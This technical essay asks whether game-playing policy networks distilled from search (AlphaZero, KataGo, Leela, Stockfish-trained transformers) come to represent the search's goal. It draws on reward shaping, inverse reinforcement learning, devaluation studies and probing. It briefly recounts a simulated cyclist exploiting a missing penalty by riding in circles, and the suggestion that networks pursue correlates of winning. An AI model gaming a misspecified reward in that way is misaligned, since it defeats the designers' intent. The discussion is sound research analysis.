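The calculations so far leave out the random noise that makes up a quarter of the root prior in KataGo, as in AlphaGo Zero. The noise is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, set in Go to concentrate on a few moves at a time. Suppose a poor move has a network probability of 0.001 and receives 0.4 of the noise. Its prior at the root becomes about 0.10. If its value is 0.5 below α, an 800-simulation search with c equal to 1 will give it about 5 visits, whereas without noise it would most likely get none. Those visits become part of the target, so the network learns to give the move roughly a hundred times the probability it would have earned without the noise.

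KataGo deliberately strengthens this effect. Wu observed that the network's first evaluation of a good move suggested by noise is often negative, so the search abandons the move before exploring it deeply enough to show why it is good. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has been visited at least once a minimum of √(2 · P(a) · N) visits. For the poor move above, the minimum is 13.

Most noise moves are bad, so Wu added a correction called policy target pruning. After the search, KataGo finds the most visited move. It subtracts up to the guaranteed number of visits from every other move, but stops before that move's selection score would reach the score of the most visited one, holding the values constant. It then removes any move left with a single visit. If a noise move turned out to be excellent, the search has visited it many times for that reason, and it keeps those visits. The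 poor move loses most of its 13 visits. In Wu's formulas, the selection score at the root uses the noisy prior, so about 5 would remain. Pruning would therefore remove the effect of the guarantee but not all of the effect of the noise. Wu compared two trained networks, and the one trained with forced visits and pruning put less probability on many bad moves near the edges of the board than the one trained without them.

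Danihelka and colleagues object to Dirichlet noise because it can spoil a policy that was already optimal. But without noise, two equally good moves can keep priors of 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely. The noise favours neither move on average, so over many rounds it pulls their probabilities together. Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, put the noise back into the Gumbel method partly for this reason, since an agent that arbitrarily prefers one of several equal moves never learns what happens after the others. In tic-tac-toe, training with the noise cut the number of bad decisions by a factor of 3.6 ± 1.2, though a result from so small a game is weak evidence about chess or Go.

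Even without noise, a move can get a high probability because it is worth examining, though it is probably bad. Imagine ten positions that look the same to the network. In one of them a queen sacrifice wins, and the search gives it 90 percent of the visits. In the other nine the sacrifice fails, has a value of −0.9 and gets 2 percent. A quiet retreat is worth −0.3 in all ten. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the average of the targets, so it will give the sacrifice a probability of about 0.11, even though the sacrifice's average value is −0.71, much worse than the retreat's. That probability is useful to a search, which can quickly check whether the sacrifice works. But if the network plays without a search, by sampling moves from its probabilities, it will lose the queen for nothing in about one in ten of these positions.

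### A policy without the exploration

Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, wanted to extract readable strategies from trained policies, and for that purpose the exploration was a nuisance. They proposed a different objective. The policy chooses one move of the game, full searches choose all the moves before and after it, and the policy's parameters change to increase the expected return. In each position that the searches reach, the gradient is

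Σ ∇π(a) · Q(a),

where ∇π(a) is the direction in which the parameters would have to change to make move a more probable. The training data contain the search's values for all the moves, and the visit counts drop out of the gradient. Soemers and colleagues did not simply maximize the policy's own return, because a policy that plays some positions badly would then learn to avoid them, even when the best line of play leads there.

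With values in place of visits, the objective is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best move, however small that move's lead. In the ten lookalike positions, a policy that maximized this objective would always play the retreat and never the sacrifice. The values affect the course of training, but such a policy would end up recording only which move was best.

The gradient is also weak for improbable moves, because it is proportional to a move's current probability. In the board game Yavalath, a player wins by making a line of four but loses by making a line of three. The program often learned the pattern for three in a row first and pushed the probability of moves that matched it close to zero. Many winning moves also match that pattern, and their gradient had almost vanished by the time the program learned the pattern for four in a row. Cross-entropy training does not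 have this problem, so Soemers and colleagues kept a policy trained on visit counts as a starting point and used the new objective to learn corrections to it.

After 200 games of self-play each, the two kinds of policy played each other without search in a range of board games. The policy with value-based corrections consistently beat the policy trained on visits, in many games by a wide margin. A control policy that received the extra training steps but still learned from visits gained much less. The corrected policies also concentrated their probability on fewer moves. Oddly, the visit-trained policies were often more spread out than the searches they imitated. A plausible explanation is that these policies, which were only weighted sums of simple board patterns, averaged over positions they could not tell apart. A deep network can tell more positions apart, so the difference between the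 two objectives may well be smaller for AlphaZero.

The value-trained policies chose better moves on their own but were often slightly worse at guiding a search. Soemers and colleagues used each policy to play out simulated games inside a tree search, then tested that search against a standard one with random play-outs. In Gomoku, the search won 28 percent of its games with the visit-trained policy and 18 percent with the value-trained one. In Knightthrough, it won 76.5 and 63 percent, and in Othello it won 69 percent with either. Soemers and colleagues attribute the difference to the visit-trained policies being more balanced and so less likely to bias the search's evaluations.

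## Must a network that matches the targets represent the objective?

A policy network could reproduce its search's move probabilities exactly, in every position, without representing the search's objective, because different objectives can lead to the same moves. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, faces the same problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full, large set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. To choose among them, it suggests heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

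### Several rewards, one policy

A corridor has three squares, called start, middle and exit. In the first two squares an agent can step forward or wait, and the episode ends at the exit. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

Under an *exit reward*, the agent gets 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Under a *delay penalty*, it gets nothing for reaching the exit but loses 0.09 whenever it waits at the start and 0.10 whenever it waits in the middle. Under a *step reward*, it gets 1 for every step forward. The table shows the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

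| Reward | Start, forward | Start, wait | Middle, forward | Middle, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit reward | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Delay penalty | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Step reward | 1.90 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The best policy is always to step forward, so someone who saw only that policy could not tell which reward had produced it.

The exit reward and the delay penalty are related by *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learning agent extra guidance. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero at the end of an episode, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

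R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path the added terms cancel, except for −Φ(s) at the state where the path begins. All actions in a state therefore lose the same amount of value, so the best action does not change. Adding these terms to the exit reward, with a potential of 0.9 at the start and 1 in the middle, gives the delay penalty. These potentials are the optimal values under the exit reward. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, that this choice makes every optimal value zero under the new reward.

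Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can alter the best policy in some environment. With the step reward, for example, an agent that could also step back at no cost would earn more by shuttling between the start and the middle than by leaving. Klassen's slides describe a real case, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

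A policy that gives probabilities to all actions reveals more than one that gives only the best. Let each action's probability be proportional to exp(10 · Q), where Q is its value. At the start, the agent then steps forward with probability 0.71 under the exit reward or the delay penalty, but 0.87 under the step reward. The probabilities separate the step reward from the other two, which remain indistinguishable because they give the same differences in value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general result. In a known environment, where random outcomes leave some further freedom, the ambiguity looks like this when every action has one certain outcome:

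| What an observer knows exactly | What it determines about the reward |
|---|---|
| All optimal action values | The reward for every possible transition |
| Probabilities of the exponential form above | The reward up to potential-based shaping |
| The set of best actions in every state | Only that the reward makes those actions best |

In the corridor, for example, the exit reward for stepping from start to middle is the value of that step minus the discounted value of the middle, 0.90 − 0.9 · 1.00 = 0. Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from a quantity inherits all of that quantity's ambiguity. A program that turns values into move probabilities and then keeps only the best move can therefore lose information about the reward at both stages but can never gain any.

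Rewards can be shaped in chess too. Suppose a player received points for every gain in material, lost points for every loss, and had to return the accumulated balance at the end of the game before receiving the usual +1, 0 or −1. The best moves would be the same as in ordinary chess. AlphaZero's policy targets could not distinguish the two rewards either, even with the prior known, because visit counts reveal at most differences in value.

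This shows what an observer can infer from a policy, not what gradient descent puts into a network. The theorems show only that matching the policy targets does not force a network to represent winning. It could still do so, especially if it shares a body with a value head. The theorems also show that a researcher could fail to find the expected level of value in a network that compares moves correctly, as would happen if an agent in the corridor used the delay penalty.

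*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine an agent's reward up to a constant. The result applies to agents whose objective also rewards some randomness. AlphaZero's chess training has neither kind of variation, because the rules and the objective stay fixed.

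Real training data cover a tiny fraction of positions, so they leave a network even more ways than the theorems do to match the targets without representing the objective. In the endgame of king and queen against king, a network might learn to choose the queen move that leaves the enemy king the fewest squares. This rule could agree with the search in every training position but, in a new one, leave the king no squares without giving check, which draws the game by stalemate.

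### The argument from generalization

A network with far fewer parameters than training examples cannot store an answer for each, so it has to find regularities. If the examples vary enough, many convenient rules stop fitting. Counting material fails on sound sacrifices, and restricting the enemy king fails on stalemates. Judging each move by its consequences works in every position, and computing those consequences may take less space than storing a long list of patterns with exceptions. For example, a single procedure that checks whether every reply allows mate covers all mates in two.

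The weakness of this argument is that rules of thumb also generalize. A network may get most moves right without memorizing positions, by combining a few thousand features such as exposed kings and pinned pieces. The network can also compute only a limited number of consequences in a single pass, even if the procedure for computing them is compact. Varied training stops the network from relying on correlates of winning only if the training positions include cases where those correlates fail.

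*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to support the argument. The result concerns an agent that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of conditions, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

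From such an agent's choices alone, they show how to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever works with an unknown probability P. The agent chooses between a goal that requires the lever to work at most r times in a fixed number of pulls and one that requires it to work more than r times. Its first action reveals its choice. When r is small, a competent agent chooses the second goal. As r increases, it eventually switches to the first, near the median number of successes. If it switches at about 30 in 100 pulls, P is near 0.3. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in this estimate to 0.07 at depth n = 101 and to 0.007 at n = 10,001.

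The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent must see the full state, have at least two actions, and never randomize. The depth of the goals matters because an agent can be optimal for goals about the next state and still reveal nothing about P. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

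Policy networks usually output probabilities, so assuming that agents don't randomize would exclude most of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption for δ below one half and also allows hidden states. The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because after the opening choice the agent in the proof can satisfy the goals by moving at random. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed.

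For a distilled chess policy, the larger difficulty is that the theorem treats the goal as an input. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues derive the model from a policy and its goals. A model of chess would specify which positions can follow which, and a player could use the same model to win, to lose as fast as possible or to trade off all the knights. The theorem also does not apply directly to AlphaZero's policy head, which receives no goal as input and has learned to pursue only one. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true within a game of chess because captured pieces do not return. Richens and colleagues stress that even where the theorem applies, it proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

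### Learning Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess search a network can learn when memorization is impossible. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate. This produced 530 million positions and 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years to compute.

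The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, received a position and a move and predicted the winning chance as a distribution over 128 equal bins. To play, it ran once for each legal move and chose the one with the highest expected value. It was trained on 57 values for every parameter, and only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions in its test had occurred in training. It still solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for the Stockfish searches that had supplied its targets. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs, compared with 2713 against programs for Stockfish with the same time limit.

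The distilled network therefore keeps much of the search's judgement and generalizes, but within limits. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, a 9-million-parameter version was rated 1539, down from 2054 in ordinary chess. The ratings come from different games and may not be strictly comparable, but 515 points is a large drop when both games have the same object.

The estimates also lacked the consistency that calculating consequences would provide. In one game the large network strongly favoured a rook capture and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. By Black's next turn the network agreed with Stockfish. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that the network had not based its estimate of the capture on how it would assess the position a move later.

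Ruoss and colleagues then compared three kinds of target in networks with 9 million parameters. One network learned the value of each move, another the value of each position, and a third only Stockfish's chosen move. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely a network's ordering of all legal moves matches Stockfish's, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no relationship. The Elo ratings are relative to the network that learned the chosen move.

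| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rank correlation | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Chosen move alone | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

Training on move values gave stronger play than training on position values, mostly because it provided more examples, since a position has one value but around thirty legal moves. With equal numbers of examples, the two networks played equally well, although the one trained on move values still ranked the legal moves more accurately. The network trained only on chosen moves was still about 250 points weaker, even though it found Stockfish's best move almost as often as the network trained on position values. Its targets did not include how good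 the other moves were, which matters whenever a player misses the best one.

Move values carry more information about winning than chosen moves do, but training on them can fail to teach a network which moves are legal. Ruoss and colleagues normally restricted their networks to legal moves. When they let the networks choose among all 1,968 moves in their notation, the network trained on move values chose a legal one in only 0.5 percent of test positions. Stockfish had never assigned values to illegal moves, so training had not pushed their scores down. The network trained on chosen moves picked a legal one 99.5 percent of the time.

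Ruoss and colleagues suspected that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap between networks trained on chosen moves and networks trained on values. Later results are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of the training target. Monroe and colleagues' Leela network, which learned from the search's move distributions, was rated 2374 using its policy alone, against 2299 for the 270-million-parameter network in the same pool. It also needed less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. But an older convolutional Leela network of about the same size was rated only 2096 with its policy, so much of the improvement probably comes from the architecture.

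### Drifting in won positions

The strong networks of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to finish the game in completely winning positions, and could end up with a draw or even a loss. In one position, a knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three moves, but the network gave a different knight check that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still have won if the network had completed it, but the network evaluated each position with no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch to another winning plan on every turn.

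The cause is how the researchers encoded the targets. Stockfish gives a forced mate as a number of moves, and they converted every such result to a winning chance of 100 percent, so mate in three and mate in thirty became the same target. The top bin also begins at 99.2 percent, which is an advantage of about 13 pawns under their conversion formula, so it included many winning moves without a forced mate. Finer bins could separate some of those moves, but not the forced mates, which were equal before the binning. Training on chosen moves would not have restored the difference either, because the researchers broke ties between equally valued moves arbitrarily.

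In one sense the network inherited its objective too faithfully. A player who never errs and only wants to win has no reason to prefer a quick mate to a slow one, and AlphaZero's return is also +1 for both. But Stockfish's values are based on Stockfish's skill in the moves that follow, and the network has to play those moves itself. If it had a 1 percent chance of spoiling the win on each move, it would complete a mate in three 97 percent of the time and a mate in five 95 percent of the time. If it drifted for fifty moves, its chance of still having the win would be about 60 percent.

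A different encoding could keep the distance to mate. Multiplying the value of a win by 0.99 for each move it takes would put the two knight checks in different bins. But this would also change the objective, because a certain win in a hundred moves would be worth 37 percent, less than a 50 percent chance of winning in ten moves.

Ruoss and colleagues used a patch instead. Whenever the network rated its five best moves above 99 percent, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose among the five. They also lowered the value of any move that would draw immediately by repetition, since the network could not see earlier positions. The Lichess ratings therefore include some help from search in the positions where the network had trouble finishing. Ruoss and colleagues thought drifting might still partly explain the lower rating against programs, which play on in lost positions where humans often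 resign.

A network that drifts also reaches positions that are rare in games between purposeful players, so its training gives it little guidance there. Miłosz and colleagues describe the same problem for networks that imitate a search. The training games are played with search, but the weaker network on its own reaches a different mix of positions. Their remedy is self-play without search, which trains the network on the positions it reaches and the results it gets by itself. In principle, a slow winning plan that the network often spoils then earns less than a quick one that it can finish.

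## If the goal changes, does the distilled policy change with it?

The most direct test of causal inheritance is to change the goal and see whether the moves change too. The faulty scoring code that awards a win for a king on a1 would change a search's moves without any retraining, but the distilled network would keep playing normal chess.

A frozen network will fail this test if its input contains nothing about the goal, because the same weights and input always produce the same output. The test is informative when the network receives the new goal, either as an input or through further training that concerns only the outcomes. Psychologists found a way to do the latter with rats.

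### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

In a procedure psychologists call outcome devaluation, hungry rats learn to press a lever that delivers a food pellet to a compartment called the magazine, and then to enter the magazine and eat. The experimenter next makes the food unattractive, either by feeding the rats plenty of it before the test or by pairing it with illness. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so they cannot learn during the test that pressing leads to something they dislike.

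Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two classic theories that make opposing predictions about a rat trained to press a lever for food. In Edward Tolman's theory, the rat has learned that pressing produces food, so it should press less once it stops wanting the food. In Edward Thorndike's theory, the rat has only learned to press when it sees the lever, so it should press as before.

Whether a rat's behavior changes with its goal depends on its training. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, review experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after the food it earned was devalued, while heavily trained rats kept pressing out of habit. Heavy training did not produce this habit when the rats had two actions that earned different foods.

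Daw and colleagues explain the difference with two ways of choosing, tree search and caching. Their tree for the lever task has two decisions:

- At the start, pressing the lever puts food in the magazine. Entering the magazine first earns nothing.
- Once the food is there, entering the magazine earns a reward of 1. Pressing the lever again earns nothing.

A tree search stores the steps leading to the food and the reward, then works backwards from the reward to calculate the value of each action. Entering the magazine is worth 1 when the food is there, so pressing the lever at the start is also worth 1. A cache stores only the resulting action values, with no record of the food. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's value and β sets how consistently the animal picks the better action. With β = 3, the animal presses the lever at the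 start with probability 0.95 under either method.

Devaluation lowers the reward for eating to 0. The tree search recomputes the value of both actions as 0, so it presses with probability 0.50. The cache still holds a value of 1 for pressing, so its probability of pressing stays at 0.95 until the rat presses the lever again and experiences the result.

In the model, the brain relies on whichever method gives less uncertain estimates. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so the brain mostly uses it early in training. But each step of search adds some error, and after long training the cache becomes more reliable for actions several steps from the reward.

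AlphaZero's policy targets contain less information than this cache, since they give only move probabilities. A devaluation test would be needed to find out whether the network has learned values anyway.

### Searches that rely on old values

Search and cache differ less sharply in AlphaZero, because its search seldom reaches the end of the game. A small tree in lecture slides by Daw helps to show why. From A, an agent can go to B, which offers outcomes worth 5 and 0, or to C, which offers outcomes worth 1 and 2. B is therefore worth 5 and C is worth 2. Now suppose the best outcome at B falls from 5 to 1.

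| How the agent chooses | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all the way to the outcomes | 1 | 2 | C |
| Searches one step, then uses stored values | 5 | 2 | B |
| Repeats a stored move | none | none | B |

AlphaZero searches only part of the way to the end of the game, then evaluates positions with its value head, which learned from results under the old goal. If an engineer edited the scoring code at the start of a game so that checkmating the opponent counted as a loss, the search would play much as before until checkmate was close enough for it to reach.

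Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, ran a similar test on MuZero, which searches with a learned model. The agent can end an episode at one place for a reward of 4 or at another for a reward of 2, and it trains until it reliably goes to the first. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1 and continue training with the agent confined to a small area around that place. Afterwards they start it midway between the two places. An ideal planner would go to the second place at once, since it has seen the new reward and already knows the way.

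In a version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, MuZero did not fully adapt when the goal changed. The researchers measured the shortfall as the number of further training steps, weighted by how often the agent failed to reach the better reward, so an ideal planner would score 0. At its best setting MuZero scored about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model. Doubling MuZero's search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference.

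Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, partly attribute MuZero's failure to adapt when the reward changes to its stored values. MuZero updates these only for the states it visits, so training near the changed reward leaves the values elsewhere out of date. In a grid world, they compared two simple planners that had learned the original task equally well. The planner that used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states adapted, while the one that updated only the value of its current state did not.

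A planner whose model predicted two steps at a time also failed, because its predictions were based on the agent following its old policy in between. AlphaZero's value head has the same weakness, since it predicts the results of games between players who both pursue the old goal.

### Komi, rules and points in KataGo

Some changes of goal reach KataGo's policy because its network receives them as inputs. In Go, Black moves first, and White gets extra points, called komi, to make up for it. Changing the komi changes which final boards count as wins. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. Wu gave the network the komi, the rule on repeated positions (ko), and whether players may make suicidal moves. The last two mostly affect which moves are legal rather than what an outcome is worth.

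Wu varied all of these in training. The komi usually came from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, but in 5 percent of games the standard deviation was 10. The policy targets therefore came from searches in which winning required different margins. If Black is heading for a lead of 10 points on the board, Black can win with safe moves at a komi of 7.5 but has to take risks at 17.5. The policy can switch between safe and risky play in a single pass, without retraining.

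The policy does respond to a changed goal, but this is weak evidence that it chooses moves by their effect on the result. A large enough lookup table with separate moves for each komi would respond in the same way. A better test would be to leave a range of komi values out of training and check the policy's moves there, which Wu did not report doing. The network also doesn't necessarily use its inputs properly. In the passing attack, for example, KataGo passes too early and loses under the rules in force.

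KataGo's search also has a goal beyond winning. It maximizes the expected value of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the margin that the network predicts when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards extra points, with less and less for each point far from x₀. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and to 0.4 after that.

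The weight c can change which move the search chooses. Suppose the board is 19-by-19 and the predicted margin is 10.5 points. A safe move is certain to win by half a point, while a riskier move wins by 20.5 points 95 percent of the time and loses by 5.5 points otherwise. With c at 0.4, the safe move is worth 0.88 and the riskier one 1.01, so the search chooses the riskier move. With c at 0, they are worth 1.00 and 0.90, so it chooses the safe move.

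Users can change the balance between winning and score without changing the network. *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022), a thread on a Go forum, mentions separate settings for the two in KataGo's configuration. The weight on score is not among the network inputs that Wu lists, so a new setting changes the value the search assigns to outcomes but not the network's priors. The policy still proposes moves that suited the settings used in training.

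A user who wants the policy itself to play for a larger margin can try entering a false komi. If the real komi is 7.5, entering 17.5 should make the policy play Black for a win by more than 10 points. If this works, it is only because training covered games with such a komi.

### Draws in Leela Chess Zero

Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so its search can change the value of a draw without retraining. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) shows a sample output of 39.5 percent wins, 32.4 percent draws and 28.1 percent losses. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the expected value is 0.114. Suppose another move offers 30 percent wins, 60 percent draws and 10 percent losses. Its value is 0.20, so it is the better move. In an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a loss for White, White's values become −0.21 and −0.40, so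 the first move is better.

Leela's contempt setting adjusts its win, draw and loss probabilities for the difference in strength between the players. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* describes how this leads Leela to play more sharply against a weaker opponent. However, Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) warns that "the implementation doesn't affect the policy" and recommends searching at least 10,000 positions.

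The formula for AlphaZero's visit shares helps explain why the search has to be so long. Suppose a quiet move has a prior of 0.9, a sharp move has a prior of 0.1, and the exploration constant is 1. For the sharp move to get more visits, its value must be higher than the quiet move's by about 0.056 in a search of 800 simulations, but by only 0.016 in a search of 10,000. A short search under the new goal therefore tends to return the moves that suited the old one.

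An earlier setting, which changed only the score for a draw, had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. The old priors may have been part of the reason, but the developers did not isolate the cause and concentrated on making the predicted probabilities more realistic. Re-weighting also has the weakness that Wan and colleagues found in the two-step planner. Predictions learned from ordinary games describe players for whom a draw is better than a loss, and White would play differently if a draw were no better than a loss. The project once trained a network entirely on Armageddon games, which builds the new goal into the policy targets.

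### Hex with the result reversed

*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a devaluation test of a distilled policy. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and the player who links two opposite sides of the board wins. In misère Hex, that player loses. The researchers trained one network on each game, using an 11-by-11 board and a method like AlphaZero's. Each network then played the other's game, without further training, against the network trained for it, and lost all 300 games.

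All the players searched with 800 simulations per move, guided by both the policy head and the value head. The searches applied the correct rules, but on a 121-cell board they rarely reached the end of a game until late in play. Before that, a value head trained on Hex would have rated progress towards a link as good when it was bad. The clean sweep shows how badly a search can do with a network trained for the opposite goal, but not how much of the damage came from the policy. The policy could not have adapted to the new goal, because the network's input did not include the winning condition.

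Soemers and colleagues then trained the Hex network on misère Hex for 20 hours. It won 98 percent of its games against a network that had trained for 20 hours on misère Hex alone. When they reset the last layers before both outputs and repeated the training, it still won 93 percent, so most of what carried over was in the layers shared by both outputs. These layers could hold knowledge of which stones connect, which would help a player avoid a link as well as make one. The transferred network had also trained for twice as long, which may explain some of its lead. Transfer from misère Hex to Hex brought no advantage (the transferred network won 45 percent). Twenty hours is also long enough to learn misère Hex from scratch, so we can't tell from this result whether the network reversed an existing representation of winning or learned a new one.

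### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to change the objective of a search and then measure the distilled policy on its own. A useful experiment would follow the rat studies by teaching the network about the new outcomes without showing it any new moves. Researchers could take the Hex network, freeze both heads, and train only the shared body to predict results under the misère rule, using positions close to the end of the game. With the value head frozen, the network could fit the new results only by changing what the body passes to that head. They would then look at the policy's moves in earlier positions.

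If the policy relies on the same representation of the result, it should start to avoid links, although it has never received a policy target from misère Hex. If it relies on something else, its moves should stay the same or get worse in no consistent way. Changing the body could disturb the policy either way, so the researchers would need to compare it with a network trained for as long on randomly assigned results. They would also have to check that the value estimates had reversed in the earlier positions where they test the policy, because otherwise the new goal would not have reached them.

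A version that needs less compute would skip the training and directly edit the network's internal estimate of the result, but researchers would first have to find such an estimate.

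## Do game networks represent who is winning, and do their moves agree with it?

AlphaZero's policy and value heads share layers, and training the value head to predict game results puts information about who is winning into those layers whether or not the policy head uses it. Most probing studies of game networks therefore can't show that the policy uses this information just by finding the likely result in the shared layers' activations.

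Suppose a very small network body passes only two numbers to its heads. The first, the standing, measures how well the player to move is doing. The second, the pattern score, measures how closely the position resembles those where a queen sacrifice was right. If the value head uses only the standing and the policy head uses only the pattern score, a probe will recover the standing perfectly, but changing the standing will never change a move.

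To find out whether imitating a search produces information about the game's result, researchers need a policy network trained only on the search's moves. If a simple probe could recover the likely result from that network better than from the raw board or an untrained network, the imitation must have put the information there. The separate policy network that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained for AlphaGo Zero would suit this experiment, and so would the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained only on Stockfish's chosen moves. Researchers can test whether the policy uses the information by intervening on the activations. This also works on a network whose policy and value outputs share a body, but it does not show which part of the training created the information.

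### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed DeepMind's own chess network. Its body has 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. They fitted linear probes to each block at many points in the network's training, and each probe could use only a small part of the block's activations. The targets were more than a hundred chess concepts, from pairs of bishops to the total score that Stockfish 8's evaluation function gives a position. For numerical concepts, they trained the probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

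Once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, the probe accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's score from the tenth block onwards. The same kind of probe did very badly early in training. The trained body therefore contains a fairly accurate estimate of who stands better, in a form that was not there at the start.

The probe's largest errors suggest that the network's body encodes information that Stockfish's formula leaves out. In 12 extreme cases the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The formula can leave out an imminent capture because Stockfish's search will play it out, but the AlphaZero network often has to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange.

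Another probe tested for checkmate threats by the opponent, and its accuracy rose from block to block. McGrath and colleagues link this to the policy part of the training loss, which indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of its moves. But an approaching checkmate matters just as much for predicting the result, so the value part of the loss could also have taught the network to represent it. They acknowledge that their probes cannot show causation, and warn that altering the activations directly might push the network into states where its later computations make no sense.

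They also tried to predict the value head's output from human concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. Since the value head guides the search, the early policy targets probably favoured winning material too. This fits Turner's suggestion that the learned parts of AlphaZero might pursue a correlate of winning, such as capturing pieces, although the correlate changed during training.

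*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that starts from AlphaZero's activations instead of a list of human concepts. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that help explain AlphaZero's plans. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it appeared to be new to human chess. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied puzzles that illustrated the concepts.

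Teaching a concept is a stricter test than probing for it, because the concept has to help another player. But it does not show that AlphaZero's own policy head relies on the concept. The grandmasters also saw parts of AlphaZero's search tree as explanations, so whatever they learned came partly from the search.

### Winning patterns in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, compared what a Hex network represents with what it does. They studied AlphaZero-style programs on a 9-by-9 board at 21 points in training, using nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a *bridge*, for example, a player's two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the stones by filling the other. When a bridge completes a chain between the player's two edges, the player can force a win, so detecting such a bridge comes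 close to detecting who is winning.

For each pattern, they trained linear probes on 2,500 boards with and without it. As a control, they rearranged the contents of the cells in the same way on every board. The rearranged boards contained the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns, and they counted only accuracy above this control. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per pattern on which the program would lose unless it answered the opponent's threats correctly.

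By the end of training, the programs used all the connecting patterns to win, and the probes could detect them. The probes were worse at detecting *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them, and in a quarter of the tests the program still played pointless moves. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the result stays the same. Pointless moves are as compatible with AlphaZero's objective as slow mates are when the game is already decided, but in an undecided game they give the opponent a free turn.

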